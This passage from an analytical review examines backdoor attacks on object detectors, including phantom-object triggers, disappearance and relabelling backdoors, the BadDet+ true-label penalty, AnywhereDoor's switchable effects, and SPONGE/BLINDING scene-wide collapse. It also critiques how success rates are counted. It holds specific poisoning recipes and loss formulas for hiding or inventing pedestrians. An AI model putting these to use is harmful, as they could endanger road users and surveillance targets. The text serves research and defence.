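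The usual success rate measures only whether the false label appears, so it misses cases where the detector also reports the true class. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the regional attack from *BadDet* on COCO, it succeeded on more than 99% of triggered objects, but the detectors still found the true class on 45% to 76% of them. Driving software that receives both "stop" and "speed limit" for one sign might well stop, and the attack would then have achieved little.

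Chan and colleagues had checked for surviving true labels more crudely, by scoring the triggered images against the original, correct annotations. The mAP of the regional Faster R-CNN on COCO was only 5.3%, compared with 36.1% on clean images, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that keeps the true label on nearly half of the objects. But Dunnett and colleagues poisoned only one object per image, whereas Chan and colleagues relabelled every object that was not a person. Dunnett and colleagues also used a smaller trigger, a square of at most 24 pixels instead of 29. Poisoning fewer objects with a smaller trigger may leave more true labels in place, so how common duplicates are would depend on how the attacker poisons the data.

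Dunnett and colleagues trace the duplicates to the way detectors assign predictions to objects during training. DINO matches one prediction to each annotated object, so that prediction receives the whole correction for a relabelled car. Faster R-CNN and FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors, match several predictions to the same car and spread the correction over them. If one of those predictions stays confident in "car", the detector can produce a duplicate. Both detectors still produced some duplicates even when the poisoning rate was 100%.

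### Penalising the true label

*BadDet+* attacks the surviving label directly. Its training procedure adds a penalty whenever a predicted box overlaps a triggered object and still has a high score for that object's true class:

P = Σ −log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

Here z is the logit for the true class, the raw score before the network converts it into a probability, and τ is a threshold that the attacker sets. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sum runs over every predicted box whose IoU with a triggered object exceeds a set value.

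For a box whose "car" logit is 3 above the threshold, σ(3) is 0.953, the bracket is 0.047, and the penalty is about 3.05. For a logit 3 below the threshold, σ(−3) is 0.047, the bracket is 0.953, and the penalty is about 0.05. The slope of the penalty equals σ(z − τ), so training pushes the first box's score down about 20 times as hard as the second's, which it barely affects. Dunnett and colleagues call this a log-barrier penalty, but it is gentler than the name suggests, since it is only 0.69 at the threshold and then rises by roughly one unit per unit of logit.

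Summing the penalty over all overlapping boxes removes the duplicates. Suppose three boxes cover a triggered car, and ordinary training has pushed two of them 3 below the threshold but left the third 3 above it. The total penalty is 3.15, and nearly all of it comes from the third box, which would otherwise have appeared as a duplicate.

Faster R-CNN needs a slightly different formula because its class probabilities must add up to 1. A "car" logit of 5 means near-certainty if all the other logits are close to zero, but a low probability if the "person" logit is 9. Dunnett and colleagues therefore replace z with s = z − log Σ e^(z_c), where the sum covers all the other classes. For "car", s is the log-odds of that class against all the others combined.

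The full training loss is the detector's ordinary loss plus the penalty P multiplied by a weight λ. Dunnett and colleagues set λ to 1 for FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO but to 0.001 for YOLOv5, whose ordinary loss already penalizes the true label heavily. On COCO, the detectors then output the false label for at least 97% of triggered objects and the true label for about 3% or fewer. Clean mAP dropped by about one point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but DINO's fell from 50.4 to 44.7, which a buyer could notice if they knew its usual score.

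The penalty only lowers the score of the true class, and its formula does not include the false label. The ordinary loss, computed on the poisoned annotations, determines which class replaces the true one. If the attacker has relabelled the car as "person", the network learns to predict "person"; if the attacker has deleted the car's box, the network learns to predict "background", and the car goes undetected. The same penalty therefore works for both regional misclassification and disappearance.

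It also requires control over training, because the attacker has to add the extra term to the training code and identify for the loss function which objects carry a trigger. An attacker who only publishes a poisoned dataset can do neither.

### Choosing the effect after deployment

In all of these attacks, the attacker fixes the false label before training. *AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the attacker choose the backdoor's effect while the detector is running. The attacker can make the same model miss every object, miss only people, label buses as bottles, or report objects that are not there.

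There are too many possible effects to plant a separate trigger for each. Lu and colleagues count 384 for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and 6,324 for the 80 classes of COCO. They need fewer triggers because they split every effect into removal and generation. The attacker fills in two lists with one entry per class. A 1 in the first list makes that class vanish, and a 1 in the second makes it appear. To turn buses into bottles, the attacker marks "bus" for removal and "bottle" for generation. For PASCAL VOC, the detector then has to learn 21 removal triggers, 21 generation triggers and how they combine.

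A small network, the trigger generator, converts the two lists into a patch 30 pixels square. Lu and colleagues tile copies of the patch across the whole image, so that when a detector examines one region at a time, most regions contain a complete copy. They train the generator and the detector together. They poison half of the images in every training batch with randomly chosen effects, favouring images with common classes such as "person", which were the hardest to manipulate.

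| Detector | Data | Remove all objects | Remove one class | Relabel all objects | Relabel one class as another | Add phantom objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 97.5% | 86.2% | 97.8% | 80.6% | 88.8% |
| DETR | PASCAL VOC | 96.6% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 83.0% | 98.3% |
| YOLOv3 | PASCAL VOC | 99.9% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 97.1% | 54.1% | 98.9% | 58.0% | 98.1% |
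| DETR | COCO | 94.9% | 55.5% | 98.6% | 59.6% | 99.3% |
| YOLOv3 | COCO | 96.5% | 54.7% | 79.6% | 31.4% | 49.0% |

A trigger can easily affect every object, but affecting only one chosen class is much harder, especially on COCO. Separate triggers in the style of *BadNets* had a 9.7% success rate at relabelling one class as another, against 80.6% for *AnywhereDoor* on the same detector and data. Clean mAP fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that targeting a single class sometimes affects other classes too, particularly when the target is a common one like "person".

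Lu and colleagues mention hundreds of possible class pairs, but their appendix limits the test of relabelling one object to five classes (person, car, bus, bicycle and motorbike), which make only 20 pairs. In that test, they count a success when a box with the false class covers the object, even if the true label is still there. For relabelling every object, they check only that the true label has gone, so an object that vanished would also count.

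Lu and colleagues report no test with a printed trigger, and their design is poorly suited to one because the pattern has to cover the entire picture while changing each pixel by no more than 5% of its range. *DETOUR* notes that cameras have trouble capturing such faint triggers, and Dunnett and colleagues note that Lu and colleagues specify no practical way to deploy theirs. The attacker would have to alter the video between the camera and the detector. Anyone with that access could also edit a pedestrian out of the picture, so the backdoor's main advantage is that a person watching the same feed would see nothing wrong.

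## How does a trigger produce a phantom object?

To plant a generation backdoor, an attacker places a trigger in a training image and adds a box of the target class around it. The real objects keep their correct boxes and labels. Training uses the added box like any other, so the detector learns the trigger as one more appearance of the target class. If the trigger is a small chessboard and the target class is "person", the detector learns to label the chessboard "person", just as it does cyclists, seated people and people seen from behind.

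### From a 9-pixel patch to a 60-pixel person

To poison an image in *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues pasted a patch 9 pixels square at a random position and added a "person" box, 30 pixels wide and 60 tall, with the same centre as the patch. They did this to 10% of the training images, or about 500 of the roughly 5,000 in PASCAL VOC 2007.

The chessboard patch fills 81 of the box's 1,800 pixels, or 4.5%. The rest of the box shows the original image, perhaps asphalt in one and a sofa in the next. Only the chessboard recurs in all the added boxes, so it is the one feature that reliably predicts their label. The position is just as easy to learn, because every added box is the same size and centred on its patch, so the network does not have to find the edges of an object.

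Suppose a detector that has never been trained on the trigger gives a candidate box around the patch a "person" score of 0.01. With no person annotated there, the target is 0 and the penalty is about 0.01. If the attacker adds a false "person" box, the target becomes 1 and the penalty rises to −log(0.01), or about 4.6, so training pushes the score up strongly. Few clean images contain the patch, so little else in training pushes the score back down.

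The table gives the results for the pasted chessboard. In the columns marked "with trigger", Chan and colleagues scored the detector against annotations that include the phantom.

| Detector | Data | ASR | mAP, clean | mAP, with trigger | "Person" precision, clean | "Person" precision, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 98.1% | 69.6% | 69.4% | 76.1% | 89.1% |
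| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 95.4% | 38.6% | 38.5% | 58.4% | 70.8% |
| YOLOv3 | PASCAL VOC | 98.3% | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.4% | 90.1% |
| YOLOv3 | COCO | 95.8% | 54.1% | 54.2% | 75.6% | 81.2% |

The average precision for "person" rises because the phantoms are easier to detect than the real people. The mAP over all classes changes by at most 0.2 points, so the detector performs almost as before on the rest of the scene.

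The phantom boxes had an average confidence above 0.95, and more than 95% of them scored above 0.98. An operator could not remove them by raising the confidence cut-off, because even a cut-off of 0.98 would keep nearly all of them and probably discard many real people.

Triggers showing a Pokéball, a sun or a watermelon worked about as well as the chessboard, and the attack still worked when the trigger was 10% opaque and almost invisible. Larger triggers raised the success rate.

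### Why adding an object is easier than hiding one

A disappearance trigger has to cancel features that are present, whereas a generation trigger starts from background whose "person" probability is already close to zero. As a simplification, suppose a trigger shifts the raw "person" score by a fixed amount before the network converts it to a probability. Most background boxes might have a raw score of about −5, so a trigger that adds 8 lifts them to 3, a probability of 0.95. The scores of real people vary much more. If a half-hidden person scores 1 and a clearly visible one scores 8, a trigger that subtracts 6 hides the first but leaves the second at 2, a probability of 0.88. A disappearance trigger also has to suppress every candidate box over a person, while a phantom needs only one high-scoring box.

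An attacker also needs pictures of sheep to teach a detector to ignore sheep, but can use any picture to teach it that a patch is a sheep, because adding the patch with a "sheep" label creates the training example. When Chan and colleagues changed the target class from "person" to "sheep", the phantom backdoor succeeded 98.7% of the time on Faster R-CNN with the same 10% poisoning rate.

Faster R-CNN's sampling rule, which weakened the shirt backdoor on that detector, probably also helps the phantom backdoor. Training uses at most 128 object anchors per image, and few images have that many, so it normally uses all of them, including the anchor that best fits the phantom. Background anchors are far more numerous, so training uses only a sample of them. If 6,000 anchors count as background, 20 of them lie on the person without a box, and training draws 240, then about 44% of passes over that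 image would draw none of the 20 and teach this part of the network nothing about the shirt, whereas every pass over a phantom image would teach it about the patch. This is inferred from the rule rather than measured, but it fits the table, where Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 are within half a point of each other on the same data.

An attacker can produce phantom objects with data poisoning alone. Chan and colleagues left the training procedure unchanged, and their phantom attack had the lowest poisoning rate of their four main experiments. Dunnett and colleagues found that without control over training, disappearance was consistently unreliable and relabelling worked only in limited settings. They left generation attacks, which create phantom objects, out of their redesign because they judged that existing methods "already perform well".

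They ran no generation test of their own, so that judgement rests on earlier results. Two of their main criticisms of those results are that a surviving true label can inflate the success rate and that researchers often train and test with a trigger of one fixed size. Only the second applies to a phantom, because a phantom has no true label.

Anyone who opens a poisoned image can see the false box, a "person" annotation with nobody in it. However, Dunnett and colleagues cite a 2023 attack that produces phantoms without altering any annotation.

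### Phantoms of varying size

Shin made the task harder by giving each trigger a random position and random dimensions, with a minimum size. The trigger was the same kind of near-invisible pattern as in Shin's relabelling test, and the added box matched its outline exactly. The detector therefore had to find the pattern's edges as well as detect its presence.

| Detector | Phantom objects | Hidden objects | Clean mAP, no backdoor | Clean mAP, phantom backdoor |
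|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 87.11% | 98.3% | 75.29% | 74.99% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.17% | 99.44% | 91.04% | 90.74% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.40% | 99.87% | 91.43% | 90.73% |

Generation was the weakest of Shin's three goals on every detector, which reverses the order in *BadDet*. A plausible reason is that Shin's detectors had to find the trigger's edges, whereas those in *BadDet* could repeat a box of fixed size. Shin counted an attempt as a success only if the box had an IoU above 0.5 with the trigger's outline. If the trigger is 100 pixels square and the detector draws a box 70 pixels square in the middle of it, the IoU is 0.49 and the attempt fails, even though the detector has reported a person in the right place.

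Shin's figures for hidden objects also look better next to those in *BadDet* because Shin assumes control over training and excludes from the success rate any objects the detector would have missed anyway. The comparison therefore shows that phantoms can be harder to produce when their size varies and the trigger is barely visible, but it does not show that hiding people is generally easy.

### Phantoms without a fixed place

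A trigger spread over the whole image cannot mark where a phantom should appear, so in *AnywhereDoor* Lu and colleagues attached the phantoms to real objects. Their poisoned annotations give each real object a duplicate of the same class, with a slightly shifted and resized box. The detector learns to report each object twice when the faint trigger pattern covers the image.

This worked 98% to 99% of the time on DETR but only about half the time on YOLOv3. NMS could explain part of the gap, because it discards a duplicate that overlaps its original too much, and DETR does not use it. But Faster R-CNN uses NMS and still reached 98.1% on COCO, so NMS cannot be the whole explanation.

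The local trigger in *DETOUR*, tested on DETR, behaves more like the chessboard, except that the detector reports several phantoms clustered around it. A baseline trained with a 50-pixel patch at one fixed position produced phantoms 100% of the time when the patch stayed there, and an average of 27.4% of the time across positions in the image. The equivalent baseline for global misclassification fell to 4.5%, so producing phantoms depends less on the trained position than global misclassification does, though still heavily. Varying the trigger's position, size and viewing angle during training raised the average to 99.6%, with almost no loss of clean mAP. Two image-wide patterns, a blended cartoon picture and a set of stripes, reached only about 70%.

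Chan and colleagues had already avoided the position problem by placing each patch at random. They kept the patch size fixed within each experiment, however, which matters because a physical trigger looks larger as a moving camera approaches it.

### Would a car brake for a phantom?

Chan and colleagues argue that a false "person" on a highway could make a self-driving car brake and cause an accident. Shin makes a similar point about sudden stops and rear-end collisions. Their experiments measure only the detector's output on still images, so they do not test how a vehicle would respond.

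Whether a car would brake depends partly on its estimate of the phantom's distance. Some driver-assistance systems calculate this from the height of the detected box. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the software assumes that people are 1.7 metres tall, a box 60 pixels tall puts the person about 28 metres away. A patch at that distance that spans 9 pixels in the image is about 25 centimetres wide.

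After the car has driven 14 metres towards the patch, the patch looks 18 pixels wide, and a real pedestrian's box would have doubled in height to 120 pixels. A detector that has learned only 60-pixel phantoms might keep drawing them at 60 pixels, or might not recognise the larger patch. If the box stays at 60 pixels, the software still places the phantom 28 metres ahead, as though it were moving away at the car's speed, and may be less likely to brake. If the box grows with the patch, the phantom looks like someone standing in the road, and the danger that Chan and colleagues describe becomes more plausible. Their results don't show which of these would happen, because the patch and box had the same sizes in training and testing.

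Radar or lidar would normally detect nothing person-sized where the camera-based detector places a phantom pedestrian, and the effect on the car depends on how its software resolves the conflict. A driver-assistance system that relies on one camera has no such check.

A surveillance system is simpler to disrupt, because an alarm that responds to any "person" box does not need the box to appear at a believable distance. A phantom could set it off repeatedly until the guards stopped responding. However, the guards would know where to look for the trigger because the false box sits on top of it, whereas a disappearance backdoor leaves no box to investigate. An attacker could also try to overwhelm the system with many false boxes across the scene, an effect that *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates.

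### The missing test with a printed trigger

All the phantom results above come from triggers that researchers added to image files. None of these studies reports how often a printed trigger, placed in a real scene and photographed, makes a detector output a single phantom object. By contrast, Ma and colleagues filmed 19 videos to test triggers that make objects disappear.

The other physical tests also start from a real object. The Post-it note in *BadNets* changed the label of a real stop sign. Dunnett and colleagues used photographs of traffic signs with physical triggers on them, but only to test relabelling and disappearance. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) put the trigger on an existing object to relabel or hide it.

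*DETOUR* comes closest to a physical test of phantom objects. Its trigger is an ordinary mug, photographed from several angles so that the detector learns to recognise it from any side. The researchers pasted these photographs into existing images, which tests changes in size, position and viewing angle but not the effects of real light, shadows and motion blur on the mug. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's claim that cameras can reliably activate the backdoor.

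Findings by Qian and colleagues suggest that the simpler attacks may work poorly in the real world. They attribute low real-world success rates mainly to fixed-size triggers in the poisoned images, since a trigger looks smaller as the camera moves away. They therefore scale each trigger to the box of the object that carries it. A phantom has no such object, so an attacker would have to choose a range of trigger sizes and scale the false boxes to match. Neither *BadDet*, which uses a fixed patch, nor Shin's work, which uses a pattern whose outline is the box, tests whether a detector would then predict a believable person box around a printed patch at every distance.

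Other features of the attack favour a printed trigger. It can be flat and stationary, unlike a shirt that folds and turns with its wearer, and it does not have to overcome the appearance of a real person. Print is opaque, while the chessboard in the main *BadDet* experiments was half transparent, but Chan and colleagues found that opacity made little difference. The size of the patch is a more serious obstacle. With the same 1,000-pixel focal length, a 25-centimetre patch would be only 5 pixels wide at 50 metres, where a fast-moving car would already need to start braking.

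## Can one trigger disable the whole detector?

In an untargeted backdoor, the attacker chooses neither a class to hide, as Chan and colleagues did with "person", nor a false label to assign. The detector can fail in two ways. In untargeted disappearance, it misses any object that carries the trigger, whether a bear or a stop sign, but still finds the rest. In scene-wide failure, one trigger anywhere in view ruins the output for the whole image. To hide a row of parked cars, an attacker would have to mark every car in the first case, but a single trigger on the pavement could be enough in the second.

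### Boxes with no width or height

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, used data poisoning alone to plant a backdoor that makes a detector miss objects of any class when the trigger is present. They picked objects at random from COCO, put a white patch in the centre of each, and set the width and height of its annotated box to zero, leaving the box's centre and class label unchanged. The patch was a tenth as wide and a tenth as tall as the original box, so it covered 1% of the area. Because the chosen objects came from many classes, the patch was the only feature that reliably went with an empty box.

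A box without area shares no pixels with any other box, so its IoU with every candidate is zero. A detector that sorts candidates by IoU, as Faster R-CNN does, will treat nearly all the candidates over the triggered object as background, much as if the annotation were missing. But the empty box is still in the annotation list, and the training code may match a prediction to it. The detector would then learn to predict the right class in a box too small to be useful. This could explain the phantom boxes that Dunnett and colleagues saw near triggered objects when they retested the method. They also suspect the zero dimensions.

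Like Ma and colleagues, Luo and colleagues expect people to mistake the missing boxes for ordinary annotation errors. That may work on a person looking at boxes drawn on a picture, where an empty box is invisible, but a script could find every one by searching the annotation file for boxes of zero width.

The poisoning rate was 5%. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the method counts objects rather than images, so more than 5% of images may be affected. If every image held seven objects and the attacker chose 5% of all objects at random, about 30% of the images would contain at least one poisoned object (1 − 0.95⁷).

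The table gives mAP as a percentage. Sparse R-CNN is related to Faster R-CNN but starts from a short list of learned boxes, and TOOD is a one-stage detector. In the triggered test images, every object had a patch on it.

| Detector | Clean images, no backdoor | Clean images, backdoor | Triggered images, no backdoor | Triggered images, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 36.9 | 35.2 | 10.6 |
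| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.7 | 41.1 | 39.2 | 13.5 |

The patch lowers a clean detector's mAP by two to four points, so covering part of the object explains little of the fall. Precision fell most for medium-sized objects, to between 16% and 23% of what a clean detector achieved on the same triggered images, compared with about 40% for small objects. Small objects may have been less affected because their patches are so small. An object 30 pixels across carries a patch only 3 pixels wide. Three other trigger patterns worked about as well on Faster R-CNN, with a triggered mAP between 8.8% and 10.4%.

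Luo and colleagues measured the effect only through mAP, which also falls when a detector adds false boxes or draws inaccurate boxes around real objects, so the table may overstate how many objects disappeared. Dunnett and colleagues found that the method's actual success at hiding objects varied widely between detector designs.

For a physical test, Luo and colleagues printed the patch, stuck it on objects including a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and photographed them with an iPhone. The backdoored Sparse R-CNN missed the marked objects and detected the unmarked ones. Luo and colleagues show pictures but give no success rate, as *BadNets* did for its Post-it note.

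### Training a detector to collapse

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) object in *Detector Collapse* that most earlier backdoors cause damage only near the trigger. The trigger in Lu and colleagues' *AnywhereDoor* could make every object vanish, but its pattern had to cover the entire image. Zhang and colleagues wanted a local trigger that could disable the whole detector from anywhere in the image. Their SPONGE attack floods the output with false boxes, and their BLINDING attack makes every region look like background.

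Both attacks require the attacker to control training. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the images and leaves every annotation correct, because an extra term in the loss function causes the damage. An auditor who checked the boxes and labels would find nothing wrong. The images would be harmless without the altered training code, since a detector trained on them in the ordinary way would learn to ignore the trigger.

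Training then has two conflicting aims, to detect objects well in clean images and to fail in triggered ones. If each aim has a fixed weight, one can dominate the other, so Zhang and colleagues recalculate the weights with an existing algorithm for training on several tasks. Each aim has a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of its pull on the network. The algorithm looks for the weighted average of the two gradients that has the smallest length. If the gradients are at right angles and the backdoor's is three times as long, the backdoor gets a weight of 0.1 and ordinary detection gets 0.9. A small step in the combined direction then reduces both losses by the same amount.

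The extra term in SPONGE has three parts. An objectness loss raises the network's estimate that each region of a triggered image contains some object. This produces many more candidate boxes, but detectors usually discard low-confidence candidates before NMS. A classification loss is therefore meant to raise the candidates' class probability so that they pass this filter. The published formula instead minimises −log(1 − p), which lowers the probability p, so a minus sign is presumably missing. The last part shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less. Two boxes 100 pixels square with centres 20 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.67, and NMS would normally discard one of them. If both shrink to 20 pixels square, they no longer overlap and NMS keeps both.

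BLINDING reverses the objectness loss, so that training lowers the estimated chance that each region of a triggered image contains an object. Its classification loss maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. With 80 classes, a perfectly even spread gives each class 1.25%, far below any normal confidence cut-off, so even a region that still counts as an object would drop out of the results. When Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of the loss one at a time, they found that the objectness loss mattered most.

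### What the trigger did to accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on COCO and PASCAL VOC, with 10% of the training images poisoned. The default trigger was a half-transparent chessboard covering 1/64 of the image, and each test image had one at a random position. The table gives mAP as a percentage, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | Data | No backdoor, clean | No backdoor, triggered | SPONGE, clean | SPONGE, triggered | BLINDING, clean | BLINDING, triggered |
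|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 37.4 | 33.2 | 35.8 | 0.4 | 36.0 | 6.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 49.8 | 46.6 | 47.9 | 0.6 | 48.2 | 11.1 |
| YOLOv5 | COCO | 35.3 | 32.6 | 34.5 | 2.1 | 34.1 | 8.5 |
| YOLOv5 | PASCAL VOC | 52.7 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 3.6 | 50.1 | 13.5 |

Clean mAP fell by 0.8 to 2.6 points, which a buyer would probably overlook. With the trigger present, SPONGE reduced mAP to almost zero. BLINDING reduced it somewhat less, so the detector probably missed most objects but not all.

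A detector with near-zero mAP under SPONGE may still react to people. If the shrinking loss halves the width and height of a correct "person" box, its IoU with the annotation falls to 0.25 and the detection counts as an error. A braking system might still respond to that box if it could distinguish it from the false ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested earlier attacks in the same way. Global misclassification left Faster R-CNN with a triggered mAP of 14.4% on COCO, and the phantom attack from *BadDet* left it with 17.0%. The comparison favours the new method, because a phantom attack is meant to add one false object and leave the rest of the scene alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the phantom attack's weaker result to this localised effect.

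Wang and colleagues later trained both kinds of backdoor, building 18 SPONGE and 18 BLINDING models for each combination of the same two detectors and datasets. They varied the trigger's pattern, size and position and the poisoning rate, and kept only models whose mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was above 60% on clean images and below 5% on triggered ones. Their results confirm that the method works outside the original laboratory, but do not show how often an attempt succeeds, because they discarded the failures.

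### Does the flood also slow the detector?

SPONGE is also meant to slow detection, since NMS has to compare all the extra boxes with one another. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, describe the complexity of NMS as roughly quadratic in the worst case, although Zhang and colleagues call it factorial. For 100 boxes that do not overlap, NMS makes 4,950 comparisons, and for 10,000 it makes about 50 million. The table shows processing times per image on COCO, in milliseconds.

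| Detector | Hardware | No backdoor | SPONGE | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | CPU | 99.3 | 691.2 | 7 times |
| YOLOv5 | RTX 4090 graphics card | 5.1 | 114.3 | 22 times |
| Faster R-CNN | CPU | 1,937.5 | 20,410.1 | 11 times |
| Faster R-CNN | RTX 4090 graphics card | 77.0 | 753.8 | 10 times |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the slowdown as 7 to 10 times. This is roughly the ratio of times averaged over all the hardware. The slow CPU dominates that average, so the summary understates the slowdown of YOLOv5 on a graphics card, which was much larger. That case is still the mildest in absolute terms. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.6 metres in the 114 milliseconds YOLOv5 needed, but more than 10 metres in the 754 milliseconds Faster R-CNN needed.

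A deployed system probably would not slow down this much. *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025) evaluated published attacks that overload NMS with doctored images and concluded that they have very limited effects in realistic settings. Part of that conclusion does not apply to SPONGE. The doctored images stopped working when the detector's version or size changed, but the backdoor's author trains the model that the victim will run.

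The hardware and software limits apply to both. According to Gu, Gao and colleagues, YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 candidates to NMS and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. When NMS runs on a CPU, the higher limit allows delays of two seconds, while the lower one keeps them under half a second. When it runs on a graphics card, an attack could not produce enough candidates to exceed a budget of even 100 milliseconds, according to the evaluation's calculations. The 114 milliseconds in the table is slightly over that. Zhang and colleagues do not list a confidence cut-off or a candidate limit, and either could explain the difference. Lowering the limit on reported boxes would not help, because the detector applies it after NMS.

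Some newer detectors avoid the problem by not using NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a family of models that skip it by default, although some device software cannot run that version and falls back to one that may need it. Even without NMS, SPONGE could fill the output with false boxes and burden any tracker that follows the objects from frame to frame.

### A basketball as the trigger

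Zhang and colleagues first tested patches with fixed patterns in front of a camera, using YOLOv5 trained on COCO. They used five viewing angles from 15° to 165° and five distances from 1 to 5 metres, and recorded 100 consecutive frames at every position. The patches worked well from the front and close up, and badly elsewhere.

They then changed the training images by using an image-generating model to add basketballs to clean photographs. Each ball looked slightly different, so that the detector would learn the general look of a basketball. In the test, a real basketball served as the trigger. The table gives the average share of frames in which the backdoor worked.

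| Trigger in front of the camera | Across angles | Across distances |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with a chessboard | 51.6% | 34.7% |
| Patch with a cartoon cat | 49.7% | 32.9% |
| Patch with a picture of a basketball | 47.9% | 37.6% |
| Patch with a random pattern | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| Real basketball, after varied training | 76.3% | 75.0% |

At the fifth distance, presumably the farthest, every patch failed in all frames, while the real ball worked in 40.5% of them. At the widest angles, the ball worked in about 60% of frames.

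Zhang and colleagues credit the varied training images, but the test also replaced a flat patch with a ball. A ball looks much the same from every side, while a patch seen at 15° looks like a narrow strip. Testing a real ball on a detector trained on the fixed picture would have separated the two explanations, but the table does not include that test.

Unlike the mug test in *DETOUR*, this was a real physical test, but it was small, with one detector at no more than 5 metres. The paper's title mentions autonomous driving, but the measurements do not involve a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues do not define what counts as a success in a single frame, or say whether the figures belong to SPONGE or BLINDING. Percentages of 100 frames should be whole numbers, but the table has entries such as 58.45%, so the real number of frames is uncertain.

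An everyday trigger can also go off by accident. If the trigger is a basketball, a child carrying one could disable the detector. The attacker therefore needs an object that is rare where the system operates but easy to bring there. Zhang and colleagues recommend a rare trigger.

### Damage against discretion

A guard watching a busy entrance would notice if every box vanished at once or if hundreds appeared, but might never notice a missing box around one person. Software can detect these large changes by counting boxes, since a drop from twelve cars to none between consecutive frames of a street is almost certainly a fault. BLINDING is harder to spot in a usually empty place, such as a warehouse at night, where a blank output is normal.

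Attackers who slow a detector with doctored images face a similar choice. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) overloaded NMS while keeping the detections of real objects, so that the attack would go unnoticed for longer. Gu, Gao and colleagues report that keeping these detections can make the slowdown much smaller. An attack called *Groundswell* raised processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds when the detector kept 18% of the real objects, but only to 24.0 milliseconds when it kept 64%. SPONGE is not designed to preserve real detections.

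A driver may not react in time to even an obvious failure, because the car is moving and a driver who trusts the system may not be watching its output. The outcome then depends on whether the software detects the fault and has a safe fallback, such as radar or a warning to the driver. If the detector misses one pedestrian but detects everything else correctly, the software has no sign that it should use the fallback, so this smaller failure can be more dangerous for that pedestrian.

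A trigger that disables the whole detector is harder to trace than one that creates a phantom object, because a basketball at the edge of the picture has no visible connection to the missing cars. An investigator could mistake the failure for a software crash, particularly if the detector recovers as soon as the ball rolls away. Saving video of these failures as well as the detector's output would let the investigator compare them and find the object they share. Wang and colleagues found that scene-wide backdoors also shift a detector's raw predictions on clean images, so a buyer has some chance of finding one before it is triggered.

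## What does a reported success rate count?

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and researchers define both in different ways. For phantom objects, Chan and colleagues count each pasted trigger as one attempt. Ma and colleagues count each video frame in which the bear on the T-shirt faces the camera. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) put triggers only on objects that the detector had already found without them. Dunnett and colleagues put one on every object large enough to carry it.

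| Study and goal | One attempt | What counts as success | Objects the detector would miss anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, phantom | One trigger | Target-class box on the trigger, confidence and IoU above 0.5 | Not applicable |
| Chan and colleagues, relabelling | One annotated object outside the target class | Target-class box, same thresholds | Usually failures |
| Chan and colleagues, disappearance | One annotated object of the target class | Confidence drops from above 0.5 to below | Failures |
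| Cheng and colleagues, disappearance | One object detected without the trigger | Its box is gone | Left out |
| Dunnett and colleagues, disappearance | One triggered object | No box of the true class at an IoU of 0.5 | Successes |
| Dunnett and colleagues, relabelling | One triggered object | Target-class box at an IoU of 0.5 | Usually failures |
| Ma and colleagues, disappearance | One video frame | No box on the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5 | Successes |

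Dunnett and colleagues define success rate with an IoU threshold but no minimum confidence. Luo and colleagues, who set the boxes of triggered objects to zero size, report no success rate and rely on mAP instead.

### One set of boxes, several rates

Suppose a test set shows 100 people. Without the trigger, the detector finds 80 of them with high confidence and draws no box around the other 20. When everyone has the trigger, 45 of the 80 lose their boxes, 15 keep a correct box with a confidence of only 0.3, and 20 are unaffected. The success rate depends on the counting rule and the confidence cut-off.

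| Counting rule | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every missed person, out of all 100 | 80% | 65% |
| People the trigger hid, out of all 100 | 60% | 45% |
| People the trigger hid, out of the 80 found without it | 75% | 56% |

All six figures describe the same detector, so backdoors with reported success rates of 80% in one paper and 45% in another could be equally strong.

For video, a success rate can be calculated over all frames or averaged across clips. If the detector misses the wearer in 500 of 600 frames in one clip and in none of the 60 frames in another, the rate is 76% over all frames but 42% as an average of the two clips. Ma and colleagues average the clips, so a six-second clip counts as much as a 22-second one. Weighting their indoor YOLOv3 clips by length would only change the average from 90.5% to about 91.2%. Neither method shows whether the missed frames come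 in a row, which affects software that tracks people from frame to frame.

### What the *BadDet* scores can show

Chan and colleagues report several average-precision scores alongside the success rate. They compute these scores by running the detector on two sets of images and comparing its boxes with two sets of annotations.

Clean mAP uses untouched images and true annotations, and shows only whether poisoning has damaged the detector.

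Attack AP scores detections on triggered images against the attacker's annotations, in which a relabelled car is a "person". It is high when the detector confidently predicts what the attacker annotated. For relabelling, those annotations contain only the class "person", so a "car" box that remains on the same object does not lower the score. A clean detector would also score above zero, because it would find the real people in the images. For disappearance, attack AP is undefined because the attacker's annotations contain no boxes of the target class.

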